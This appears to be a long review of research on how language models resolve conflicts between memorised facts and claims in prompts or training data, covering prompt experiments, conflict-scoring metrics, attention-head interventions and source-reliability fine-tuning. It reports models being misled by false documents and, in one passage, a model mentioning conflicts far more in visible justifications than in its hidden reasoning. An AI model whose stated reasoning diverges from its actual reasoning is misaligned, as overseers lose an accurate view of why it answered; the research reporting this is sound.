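The 33.7% result shows that GPT-5.2 could not reliably report its earlier view once it had read a plausible alternative. It does not mean that GPT-5.2 was wrong about the world two-thirds of the time. The plausible passages gave answers that the original collections also accept, and a person who reads a good argument for one of them may honestly change their mind.

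When the models saw a passage on each side, all six scored higher if the contradicting passage was absurd than if it was plausible. GPT-5.2 scored 66.6 with absurd passages and 59.7 with plausible ones, and the model from the Mistral family scored 54.4 and 41.2. Sun and colleagues conclude that more plausible text does not always have more influence. But models score higher for giving both answers, so the score doesn't measure which passage they preferred. Absurd contradictions may simply have been easier for the models to notice and mention.

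Their analysis of the errors is more informative about which answer the models preferred. When the models went wrong with two plausible passages, they gave only their own answer in 37.4% of cases and only the opposing answer in 23.1%. Here too, repeating the evidence had more effect than improving it. Repeating the opposing passage changed these figures to 14.6% and 48.1%, while adding an explanation of why the opposing answer was right, at about the same total length, left them almost unchanged at 35.7% and 23.2%.

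### Telling the model which source to use

Jeripity Venkata also varied the task, using newer models. His single-author preprint is based on 9,970 calls to five models. In one test, with 100 PopQA questions, he showed each model a false sentence under two instructions. One was to use only the document. The other was to use the model's own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors.

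| Model | Followed the sentence when told to use only the document | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 70.8% |

With no instruction, the first three models had nearly always followed such sentences. Their memories were clearly still available, and the models had only treated the document as the source for their answers. This is the best evidence so far that a model can follow a passage without believing it. It also explains why Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never kept to its own earlier answer when the conversation included it, since the model could resist a document but deferred to it by default.

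The results for Llama and DeepSeek are harder to interpret. DeepSeek V3 answered only 39.6% of the original 450 questions correctly without a document, so it may have used the sentence when it didn't know the answer. Yet it followed the sentence on 39.4% of the questions about the most popular subjects. The percentages in the table also seem to leave out replies that matched neither answer, since the breakdown by popularity gives somewhat lower figures.

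GPT-5.5's success and GPT-5.2's failure at recall may not conflict, because the two tests differed in more than the model. Sun and colleagues used full passages supporting answers that someone might reasonably believe, while Jeripity Venkata used one sentence with a randomly chosen name and warned the model about errors. Such a warning may not protect a model against a well-written article.

His data also bear on whether models stick to their wrong answers. In one version of the test, the prompt repeated the model's earlier answer and then gave the false sentence. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence 83.0% of the time when its own answer had been wrong, but 56.6% when it had been right. The other four models showed little difference. Maverick's result is the reverse of what Jin and colleagues found for ChatGPT, and this comparison is fairer because the model was given the same kind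 of evidence whether its earlier answer was right or wrong.

That reminder had surprisingly little effect on some models. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 98.2% of the time when the user's message stated its earlier answer, but 84.0% when that answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation. DeepSeek V3's rate fell from 80.2% to 53.4%. The two prompts were also worded slightly differently, so placement may not explain the whole gap.

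Jeripity Venkata proposes that three situations explain the field's contradictory results. When the model has only a document, the quality of the text matters most. When the model's own answer is also present, the strength of its memory matters most. When the task names a source, the task determines which source the model follows. This is a useful way to sort experiments, but his evidence for the first situation comes from earlier studies, since he did not vary the quality of the text himself. The paper's discussion of safety also mistakenly gives 94.6% as the rate at which GPT-5.5 followed the document for well-known facts after stating its own answer. In the paper's results, 94.6% is the rate for obscure facts, and the rate for well-known facts is 71.0%.

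### The user, the document and the model's memory

In a conversation, the user may also have an opinion. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests conflicts between a model's own knowledge, the user's claims and a document's claims. The 27 models tested were GPT-4o, its smaller version, and a range of models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. The multiple-choice questions covered common sense and school mathematics, so the results may not carry over to factual recall.

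Each question appeared in 13 versions. One had no outside opinion, four had a right or wrong assertion from either the user or a document, and eight had an assertion from both, in either order. The researchers used templates to keep the wording as similar as possible, so that the main difference was who was making the claim. They then fitted a statistical model to the results, which for correct assertions amounts to this:

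odds of a right answer = baseline × memory factor × user factor × document factor

The memory factor applies only if the model knew the answer without help, and the user and document factors each apply only if that source gave the correct answer. On the common-sense questions, GPT-4o had a memory factor of 70, a document factor of 10.5 and a user factor of 7.9, so its own knowledge mattered most, and a correct document helped it somewhat more than a correct user.

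Documents had the larger factor in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset. This preference for documents was usually modest, with the user factor averaging about 90% of the document factor. It seems to come partly from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The average ratio of the user factor to the document factor fell from 1.19 before that training to 0.85 after it in the Llama models, and from 0.95 to 0.84 in the Qwen3 models.

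Li and colleagues also tested whether models could tell helpful assertions from harmful ones. Models that had been wrong adopted a source's correct answer 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the source and dataset. When models had been right and a source gave a wrong answer, they kept their own only 31% to 41% of the time. The researchers call such models "impressionable". The label fits, but the assertions came with no track record and little supporting argument, so a model could distinguish good ones from bad ones mainly by knowing the answer or working it out.

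With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B answered half of the mathematics questions correctly unaided, and a correct assertion from either source multiplied its odds of success by about 16. With reasoning on, it answered 95% correctly unaided, and both factors fell to about 3.3. On the common-sense questions, which require less calculation, reasoning barely changed its accuracy, and the document factor rose from 17.1 to 22.5. Reasoning may therefore protect a model from bad evidence only when the model can check the answer.

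### Whether the answer mentions the disagreement

All these tests record which answer a model gives, but a user also needs to know that the sources disagree. Models rarely mention the disagreement unless asked. In the experiment with invented sources, most of the models picked a value even when they could have replied that the tables didn't settle the question.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a way to measure the problem in longer answers. A language model splits an answer into separate claims and checks each claim against every document, labelling the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Two scores follow:

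count score = conflicted claims ÷ all claims

ratio score = average over claims of [ contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents) ]

Lower is better for both the count score and the ratio score. Suppose an answer makes three claims. Four documents support the first claim and one contradicts it, while the other two claims have only supporting documents. The count score is 1/3, and the ratio score is (0.2 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.07.

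A model can lower its score by acknowledging the disagreement. If some pages recommend vaccination for everyone and others list medical exceptions, the claim that everyone should get vaccinated is conflicted, but the claim that most people should, except those with certain conditions, is not. This is because the method counts partial support from a document as support for the whole claim.

The underlying check for conflicts was 93% accurate on 2,293 test cases, and more than half of the errors that the researchers inspected were mistakes in the test data. They then gave three models 100 contested questions with contradictory web pages. The share of claims in the answers that were conflicted was 51% for GPT-5.4-Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4-Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B. Two prompts that asked for balance never lowered a figure by more than two points, and the more forceful one raised Qwen3-32B's to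 56%.

This suggests that simply asking for balance is not enough, though the score is an imperfect measure of honesty. A true claim counts as conflicted if a single bad page disputes it, so a model that correctly rejects misinformation can score worse than one that hedges. Padding an answer with undisputed claims also improves its count score.

A language model does the checking here, and it may have the same trouble with conflicts as the models it grades. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o judged whether answers matched a reference answer. Its agreement with a human grader was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between two humans. In one case, a model accurately repeated a passage's advice to treat toothache at home, including with motor oil. The reference answer was simply that home treatment is possible, but GPT-4o marked the reply incorrect because the advice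 was dangerous, which is a sensible objection but not what the researchers had asked it to judge.

Most of the justifications that Luo and colleagues collected didn't mention the conflict, but in all five models, those that did were much more likely to come with the correct answer. This doesn't prove that flagging a conflict helps a model resist a false document, since an obvious error is easier both to flag and to resist. On the psychology questions, the false documents misled the models most often and the models flagged them least often. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that models were less likely to give both answers when the opposing passage was plausible. Users are therefore least likely to be warned about the errors they would find hardest to spot.

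Some models, most noticeably Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B, flagged the conflict but still gave the false answer. This is a failure of judgement, but the flag gives the user a reason to check the answer. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned conflicts far more often in its visible justifications than in its hidden reasoning traces.

The models differed more when the researchers asked them to produce work based on the false document instead of answering a question. GPT-5.4 usually did the work and corrected the error at the highest rate. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, and when it complied, it was less likely to flag the problem. Higher stakes made little difference to how often the models flagged a conflict, even when the text was for an official document that readers would trust. The researchers gave the models no instructions about how to handle doubtful documents, so an operator who asked for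 warnings might get more of them.

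## How the network chooses between memory and context

The experiments described so far changed the text a model received and recorded its answer. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also measure which parts of the network support each answer, then alter those parts to see whether the answer changes.

### How an attention head adds to a score

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and a block called an MLP, which all add their output to the vectors. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It gives a weight to each token up to and including the current one, combines information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current token's vector.

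If the prompt ends with "The capital of Poland is", an attention head may put most of its weight on "Poland". *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head that carries the country's name to the final position and partly converts it into the capital on the way. A second head, one layer later, cannot make that conversion but amplifies whichever answer already scores highest.

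After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for every token it knows. Each comparison produces a score called a logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities. With only two candidates, the formula is:

p(memory answer) = e^(memory logit) ÷ [ e^(memory logit) + e^(context logit) ]

Suppose the memory answer has a logit of 5 and the context answer has a logit of 4, which gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. If researchers remove 2 points of support for the memory answer, its logit falls to 3 and the probabilities swap. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, so if the memory answer had started at 9, it would still have a probability of 95% after losing the same 2 points.

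Since the final vector is the sum of everything the layers added, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each head and each MLP (leaving aside a final rescaling step). To measure a head's term, researchers compare its output with the stored vectors for "Warsaw" and "London". A head that adds 1.5 to Warsaw and 0.2 to London favours Warsaw by 1.3 points. This measures only the head's direct contribution, not its effect on the input to later heads.

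### Countries, capitals and one influential head

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used this method on a simple conflict. Each prompt stated a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, then asked for that country's capital. Pairing every country with every other country's capital gave 62,992 prompts.

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* tested how models respond to prompts that state a false capital for a country. It used mainly the Pythia models, whose training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each name appeared in it. The more often a country appeared, the more often the model gave the capital it remembered. Models were also less likely to repeat a false capital that appeared often in the training text. For example, they repeated Palikir, the capital of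 Micronesia, more readily than Beijing. Longpre and colleagues found the opposite with T5, which was more likely to accept a famous person as an answer than an obscure one. One possible reason is that a city is normally the capital of only one country, so a strong memory of Beijing as China's capital counts against it as Poland's.

Yu and colleagues measured all 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B on 200 prompts, looked for heads that consistently favoured one answer, and multiplied the output of the most promising ones by various constants. Without any change, the model gave the memory answer 43% of the time and the context answer 26%. Multiplying the output of a single "memory head" by −0.7 changed these figures to 4% and 86.2%. The negative multiplier reverses the head's effect, so if it had been adding 2 points to Warsaw's score, it would now subtract 1.4.

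The intervention also changed the form of the answers. The number beginning "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those 57,440 gave the false capital, so the altered model was mostly repeating the first sentence of the prompt. About 31% of the original answers named neither city, usually because the model just repeated the country's name, and this fell to about 10%. Roughly a third of the rise in context answers therefore seems to have come from replies that had named neither city, rather than from answers that had given the memorized capital.

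The name "memory head" also slightly overstates what the head does. Yu and colleagues examined its weights and found that it promotes words about places, such as "Italy", "Brazil" and "Kansas". They concluded that it supplies geographical information and does not represent truthfulness in general. The same intervention failed on CounterFact, a collection of facts from many fields, where it reduced answers from both memory and context and produced more invalid ones.

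Pushing the model toward memory was harder. Scaling up the memory head raised memory answers only from 43% to 50%. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry with a different technique. The researchers calculated the average difference between a model's internal vectors when the false answer appeared in an irrelevant sentence and when it appeared in a relevant one, then added multiples of that difference while the model ran. A multiple of 3 was enough to make the models copy from the prompt, while restoring recall took a multiple of 30 and worked only at the tokens of the false answer. But the smaller push didn't always succeed more often. With the best settings for Gemma2-2B on PopQA, the technique restored the remembered answer 66% of the time and induced copying only 34% of the time.

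### Heads that change roles

The idea of a memory head assumes that a head does the same job in every prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested this with two versions of each false claim. One was a single sentence, such as "The name of the capital city of France is Beijing." The other was a paragraph that made the same claim and praised Beijing as the heart of France.

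One experiment set the output of each attention head in Gemma-2b to zero and measured how the probabilities changed. The table shows the four heads whose removal most helped the context answer in the single-sentence version.

| Layer and head | Change in context answer, one sentence | Change in context answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +18 points | +4 points |
| 15, 6 | +16 points | +8 points |
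| 9, 3 | +13 points | −17 points |
| 13, 5 | +11 points | −13 points |

Removing either of the last two heads helped the context answer when the prompt contained one false sentence and hurt it when the prompt contained a paragraph. By Yu and colleagues' definition, they were memory heads in the first case and context heads in the second, though Li and colleagues reverse these labels. Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads carry both memory and context, and that the balance depends on the input from earlier layers.

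The paragraphs also repeat the false answer several times, so it isn't clear whether the heads responded to coherence, repetition or length. The objection holds regardless, because a head whose role depends on any of these has no fixed role.

It also explains why combining interventions can make them less effective. With the paragraph prompts, Gemma-2b gave the true answer a probability of 3%. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised this to 12%, and removing the top three raised it to 24%, but removing the top ten raised it to only 14%.

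To show how one head could acquire both jobs, Li and colleagues analysed a simplified network with two layers. It learns to recall the answer that belongs to a subject, and also to repeat the word that followed an earlier appearance of a cue. They show that training can produce a second-layer head that does both. When a prompt contains a subject and a repeated cue, the network gives the memory answer if:

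e^(attention to subject) × strength of recall > e^(attention to context word) × strength of copying

Training sets all four quantities, and none of them measures which answer is true.

### Running the model twice

Suppose an early head and a late head both support the passage's answer. If researchers silence the early head, the late head receives different input and may start to support the memory answer instead. If it does, and researchers also silence it because it looked harmful in the original run, they remove useful support for the memory answer.

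Li and colleagues address this by running the model twice. Before the two runs, they scale each head up and down on a handful of examples that include clean prompts, false sentences and false paragraphs. They keep only the heads where scaling helps, or at least does no harm, on all three. They then run the model unaltered on the new prompt and save the outputs of the best five or ten heads. In the second run, they add or subtract multiples of these saved outputs. This can cancel the support that the late head gave the passage in the first run without deleting what it adds to the memory answer in the second.

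The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of fact, including book authors and company headquarters. The last three columns cover prompts that contain a false paragraph.

| Model | No false claim | Unaltered | Altered in one run | Altered with two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 78.1% | 0.2% | 52.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 82.5% | 0.2% | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 78.7% | 0.4% | 73.7% | 84.7% |
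| Olmo-7B | 77.0% | 1.8% | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 59.8% | 0.0% | 51.6% | 63.5% |
| Phi2-2.7B | 62.4% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 50.2% |

The unaltered models almost never gave the true answer, but it was recoverable in most cases where they had known it. This agrees with Jeripity Venkata's finding that models can follow a document while their own answer remains available. Instructing Gemma-2b to ignore the paragraph raised its accuracy only to 10.5%, though these were base models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

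The researchers had chosen the heads using only capital cities, so the method generalized better than Yu and colleagues' single head. It generalized less well when they used it to increase reliance on the prompt. Gemma-2b's average score on five tests of this use rose from 45.0% to 66.2%, but much of the gain came from the test of altered proverbs they had used to choose heads for this purpose, where the score rose from 26.5% to 74.6%. On questions with swapped names in the passage, the score rose from 38.7% to 58.4%.

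Someone has to decide in advance whether the model should follow its memory or the context, and Li and colleagues leave that decision to the user. A model set to resist false paragraphs about capitals would presumably also resist a true report that a country had moved its capital.

### Thirty-one models and several wordings

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give the newest account of what governs the choice. They repeated Yu and colleagues' experiment on 31 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters, and added five other kinds of fact.

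Larger models tended to answer from memory more often (rank correlation 0.53), partly because some smaller models lacked the relevant facts. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the book authors even without a false claim in the prompt.

The effect of a country's frequency was clear in 17 of the 31 models. Pythia-12B gave the memory answer for 10.9% of prompts about the rarest tenth of countries and 74.5% for the most common tenth. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such trend. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models, trained on about 120 times as much text as Pythia, may have firmly learned the capitals of even rarely mentioned countries. They also note that they had to estimate frequency from general word counts because Qwen's training text is not public. The base version of Qwen3-14B also showed no upward trend, although it gave the memory answer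 21% to 32% of the time. This weakens a simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B, which is that it gave the memory answer less than 3% of the time in every group, leaving little room for a trend.

Small changes to the prompt often mattered more than the model or the fact. The table shows some of the largest effects.

| Change to the prompt | Model | Context answers before | Context answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
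| False sentence stated twice | Pythia-2.8B | 29% | at least 85% |
| Unrelated biology text before the question | Pythia-2.8B | 29% | 93% |
| "is London" changed to "is not London" | Pythia-12B | 51% | 9% |
| "is London" changed to "is not London" | Pythia-160M | 96% | 97% |
| False sentence replaced by a coherent passage | Qwen3-Base-8B | 39% | 97% |

The smallest Pythia model ignored the word "not" entirely, and the 2022 system trained on 100 passages usually ignored it too. The coherent passages raised the share of answers taken from the context in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. The biology text, which did not mention capitals, had no consistent effect across the models, but it lowered the share by 38.8 points in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3.

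The wording of the question had the largest effect. In the usual question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B never favoured the memory answer. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the equivalent for another country, the model favoured the memory answer 95% of the time, even though the fact and the false sentence were the same. Testing only one of these wordings would therefore give a misleading picture of how often the model defers to the prompt.

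Training after pretraining had no consistent effect either. It reduced memory answers by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised them by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned version of Ministral-3. The researchers gave every model plain text without the usual chat formatting and limited written answers to ten tokens, so the results may not describe how these models behave as chatbots or when they reason before answering.

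They also applied the final scoring step to the vectors at every layer, to see where one answer began to score clearly higher than the other. In all the families, this happened only in the second half of the network. Earlier layers may still have contained the relevant information in a form that this method cannot read.

### A signal of authority

Multiplying an attention head's output by −0.7 puts the network in a state it might never reach on its own. The intervention shows that the head can change the answer, but not that normal variation in the head's output explains why a model accepts one claim and rejects another.

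Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, addressed this by exchanging only values that occur naturally. They told models either that "The grass is definitely purple" or that an unverified rumour said so. Using similar prompts with true claims, they found the direction in which the internal vectors differed between confident and doubtful wordings. They then swapped the values along this direction between the confident and doubtful prompts.

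Shih and colleagues report that this reproduced 68% of the effect of the wording in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, but those figures add the effects of both exchanges, so a perfect result would be 200%. On average, each exchange reproduced 34%, 28% and 15% of the effect. Random directions had almost no effect, so the models seem to use this signal, along with others that the researchers did not isolate. The signal is also fairly specific to the subject. On questions about materials, a direction learned from colours had only about 15% as much effect as one learned from materials.

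The signal responds to how a claim is presented, and writers can add "definitely" to false claims. The word made the models more likely to say that grass is purple.

These studies show that parts of a network make competing contributions to an answer, and that researchers can measure and shift those contributions. They have not found a part that distinguishes true claims from false ones, but their designs would make one hard to recognise. In the factual conflicts they tested, the false answer was in the prompt and any true answer came from memory, so such a component would have looked like one that simply promoted answers from memory. Researchers could tell the two apart by repeating the measurements on cases like those of Kortukov and colleagues, where a real passage corrects a wrong memory. A component that distinguished true claims from false ones should then promote the passage's answer,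 while an ordinary memory head would still promote the error.

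## Fine-tuning on biographies that contradict each other

In the experiments so far, the conflicting evidence was in the prompt, where a model can compare two passages before it answers. During training, two contradictory texts may be thousands of batches apart, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights after each small batch. When someone later asks about the disputed fact, neither text is in the prompt, so the model can't compare them and has only their effects on its weights.

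In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns from two incompatible accounts that appear equally often. If only the number of texts mattered, the model should favour each account about half the time. The researchers suspected that it would more often favour the account in the more trustworthy kind of writing.

### Two life stories for each person

The researchers used GPT-4 to help invent 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They then gave each person a second biography that differed on all five points. Because the people were fictional, the model had no knowledge of them before fine-tuning.

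To compare two styles of writing, the researchers gave each person two conflicting life stories, one in each style. In a newspaper-style biography, Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing in May 2012 and studied wildlife biology at Stanford. In a novel-style one, she was born in Paris in October 1803, "destined to make a mark". The researchers wrote each story using five templates, chosen at random from the 50 for its style, so every person had ten biographies.

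They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on this mixture for five epochs. Then they completed plain sentence openings, such as "Olivia Hamilton's birthday is", with each of the two dates and checked which version the model gave a higher probability.

preference score for A over B = pairs where A's version is more probable ÷ all pairs

A score of 50% means no preference.

| Comparison | Birth date | Birthplace | University | Major | Employer | Average |
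|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 80.1% | 58.2% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 63.9% |
| Scientific report over novel | 75.5% | 53.4% | 57.2% | 62.6% | 60.2% | 61.8% |
| Newspaper over social media | 77.6% | 58.5% | 61.3% | 53.7% | 52.5% | 60.7% |
| Good over poor spelling | 74.5% | 66.3% | 54.4% | 48.1% | 54.0% | 59.5% |
| Scientific report over social media | 76.0% | 55.5% | 54.3% | 55.8% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
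| Newspaper over scientific report | 48.3% | 49.1% | 55.5% | 48.5% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Social media over novel | 52.9% | 51.4% | 46.2% | 54.7% | 45.8% | 50.2% |

The model favoured the two formal styles, newspapers and scientific reports, over the two informal ones, social media and novels. It showed almost no preference between the two formal styles or between the two informal ones. It also favoured correct spelling over misspelling.

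Birth dates raise these averages a lot. Without them, the preference for newspapers over novels falls to 59.9%, for newspapers over social media to 56.5%, and for good spelling to 55.7%. Small differences on a single attribute probably mean little, since the university score for newspapers over scientific reports was 55.5% even though neither style was preferred overall.

The score also doesn't measure confidence. A reasoner who considered newspapers even slightly more reliable than novels, and had nothing else to go on, would rank the newspaper's version first for every person and score 100%. The actual score of 63.9% means that the novel's version ranked first in more than a third of the pairs, so style was only one of the factors in the ranking.

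### Credible or just easier to learn?

Li and colleagues repeated the test with sentences in a novel's style, such as one about a birthday on an "unforgettable day", because the plain test sentences might have resembled newspaper writing more than fiction. The average preference for newspapers over novels barely changed, at 64.8%, but the birth-date score fell from 80.1% to 57.0% and the score for majors rose from 63.7% to 83.5%. Their conclusion that the style of the test sentence had no significant effect therefore holds for the average but not for individual attributes.

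They also trained the model on one style at a time, with no contradictions, and tested it with multiple-choice questions. It learned facts from newspapers and scientific reports faster than facts from novels and social media, and was more accurate on them at the end of training. It also learned faster from correctly spelled text.

Li and colleagues treat this as more evidence of the same preference, but it also suggests a more ordinary explanation. A novelistic style can put many words between a name and a date, and a misspelling like "hiyer edukashun" replaces a familiar phrase with an unfamiliar string. The model may have favoured the newspaper's version because it was easier to learn, regardless of what the style implied about its reliability.

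Other models also preferred newspapers to social media. Pythia-6.9B favoured newspapers 77.3% of the time, much more often than LLaMA2 did. Two Chinese models, tested on translated templates, favoured them 60.1% (Baichuan-7B) and 57.2% (deepseek-llm-7B) of the time. Both Chinese models favoured good spelling over poor spelling 58.8% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Pythia. Within the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers grew with model size, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it depends on high-level features that only larger models pick up.

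In another test, each person had ten contradictory biographies, each written in a different style. The model most often gave the highest probability to the versions written like textbooks, newspapers, scientific reports and Wikipedia.

### Learning which newspaper to believe

Li and colleagues propose that these preferences come from consistency. Facts in news reports often turn up again in other texts, while facts about characters in novels usually don't. Learning facts from text written in news style therefore helps the model predict later text, and it may go on to do the same with news reports about people it has never encountered. On this account, the model only needs to recognise the features of texts that other texts tend to confirm, without any concept of what a journalist does.

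To test this with sources whose reputation they could control, the researchers had GPT-4 invent two sets of newspaper names. They began biographies with "According to" and one of these names. Before training, the model they trained had no reason to favour either set.

They then divided the invented people into two groups. For people in the evidence group, the training text included one biography credited to each set of newspapers, and also uncredited biographies, most of which agreed with the first set. For people in the test group, it included only the two credited biographies. With a ratio of 9:1, each person had these texts:

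| Biographies for each person | First set's version | Second set's version |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence group, credited | 1 | 1 |
| Evidence group, uncredited | 9 | 1 |
| Test group, credited | 1 | 1 |
| Test group, uncredited | 0 | 0 |

The researchers measured the preference only on the test group. Nothing in the training text corroborated either version of these people's lives, so a model that only counted texts would have scored 50%. LLaMA2-7B scored close to 50% when the uncredited biographies in the evidence group were evenly divided. As the ratio became more lopsided, the model increasingly favoured the newspapers whose other stories had been corroborated. At 9:1, the preference grew gradually over repeated passes through the data and levelled off around the tenth.

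This is much better evidence than the comparison of styles, because the two sets of biographies used the same neutral templates and differed only in the newspaper's name. Ease of learning can't explain the result unless one set of names happened to be easier, and then the preference should also have appeared when the evidence was balanced.

Because the effect rises gradually with the ratio, though, it seems closer to a habit whose strength depends on how much it helps with prediction than to reasoning about which sources to trust. An ideal reasoner who thought majorities even slightly more likely to be right would soon be confident in a newspaper that sided with a 6:4 majority on every one of a large number of people.

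In a variant of the experiment with a subtler cue, every credited biography cited *Global News* with a volume number, which was below 1,000 for one group of texts and above 1,000 for the other. The model again came to favour the better-corroborated group, although it had to generalise across many numbers. Li and colleagues suggest that it compared each number with 1,000. It could also have used the number of digits, since only the larger numbers have more than three.

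The model's internal vectors for newspapers from the same set moved closer together when the newspaper's name came at the start of each biography, but not when it came at the end. A model reads from left to right, so a name at the end cannot affect how it processes the facts before it.

Finally, the researchers tried to undo the preference they had found between writing styles. Without any corroborating biographies, the model favoured newspapers over novels as before. When the uncredited biographies supported both styles equally, the preference disappeared, and when they supported the novels 9:1, the model favoured the novels. So a fairly small amount of fine-tuning can reverse a preference from pretraining. That the preference disappeared when the evidence was balanced also counts against the idea that newspaper text is just easier to learn, because the templates were as easy to learn as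 before.

### Random tags for true and false definitions

A year earlier, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) reported a similar effect with a stricter design. The model first learned which source was reliable and only later was trained on new claims from it, whereas Li and colleagues trained on the evidence group and the test group together.

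The researchers took 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias. Some training examples were definitions, which stated whom an alias stood for. Others were questions about that person's gender, dates of birth and death, region, occupation and nationality, with the alias in place of the name. Each definition began with one of two meaningless six-character tags. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers to the questions, while those with the other never did.

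| Training stage | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | "xyz" is Cleopatra | "abc" is Socrates | "xyz" was a queen; "abc" lived in the UK |
| Two | "bgn" is Darwin | "qwe" is Curie | None |

In stage one, about 1,000 people had definitions with each tag. In stage two, the model saw only definitions, about 320 with each tag, for new people and aliases. The researchers then asked it questions about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the definition. If the tags had made no difference, the model would have done equally well with both.

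Pythia-2.8B answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions carried the reliable tag. The researchers describe the difference as small but significant. It appeared across 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases, so no particular string can have caused it. The difference was larger when the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias.

They call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because nobody designed the training to produce it. During stage two, the training objective treated both kinds of definition alike, and the model learned to predict the text of each equally well. But when it answered questions later, it used the content of one kind more than the other.

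The effect was weaker when the tags predicted truth less consistently. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and learned the definitions that fitted the questions and answers. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, the model learned false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though questions and answers in the training data contradicted those false definitions.

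Krasheninnikov and colleagues also gave some stage-two definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one. The researchers say they are unsure why. If stage one mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, that would explain equal results for the other two tags, but not better results for the new one. When the researchers combined both stages into one round of training, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

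Among the Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size. It also appeared in Llama2-7B, in the larger GPT-Neo models, on a separate set of questions about films and books, and in an image-recognition network. The main text lists T5-3B as another success, but the evidence in the appendix is much weaker. T5-3B seems to have shown no effect with the two-stage design and the questions about films and books.

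The effect also depended on word order. It appeared when the definition put the alias before the person's name, as in "xyz Cleopatra", but mostly vanished when the name came first. This resembles the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. Word order could also confound Li and colleagues' comparison of writing styles, because newspaper and novel templates may differ in how often a person's name comes before the facts about them.

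### Why a tag would change learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues find it helpful but not sufficient to describe the model as having learned that one tag means "this is true" and the other "this is false". Knowing what a tag means would let a model interpret a tagged sentence in its context, but it doesn't explain why training on the sentence should more strongly affect the model's answers to later questions, which contain no tag.

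They looked at two mechanisms. In one, the model stores all the definitions but learns to retrieve only those that carried the reliable tag. If so, when the model answers a question about an alias, its internal vectors should encode which tag the alias had. A simple classifier trained on those vectors could not recover the tag under the standard word order, which makes this mechanism unlikely.

The other mechanism depends on how similar the directions are in which different training examples push the weights. If the definition "xyz Cleopatra" pushes them in a similar direction to a question that calls the queen "xyz", learning the definition will also help the model answer the question. After stage one, new definitions with the reliable tag were more similar to their matching questions in this respect than those with the unreliable tag. The model had not yet trained on these definitions,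 so stage one had changed how it would learn from them. The researchers could not establish the cause. Larger training batches weakened the effect, as one theory of the training algorithm predicts, but they also made the model worse at everything else.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) proposes that the model learns which of several sources' claims fit the rest of the data, and infers that a source is reliable because this would explain the pattern. This could be true alongside either mechanism, since it describes what the model infers and not how the weights carry out the inference.

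### Later tests

*Taken out of context* (2023), which came out at about the same time as the first version of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' paper, gives the clearest numbers. The researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave different descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained an uncredited description that agreed with one of the outlets. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

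| How often the uncredited text agreed with TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's description |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

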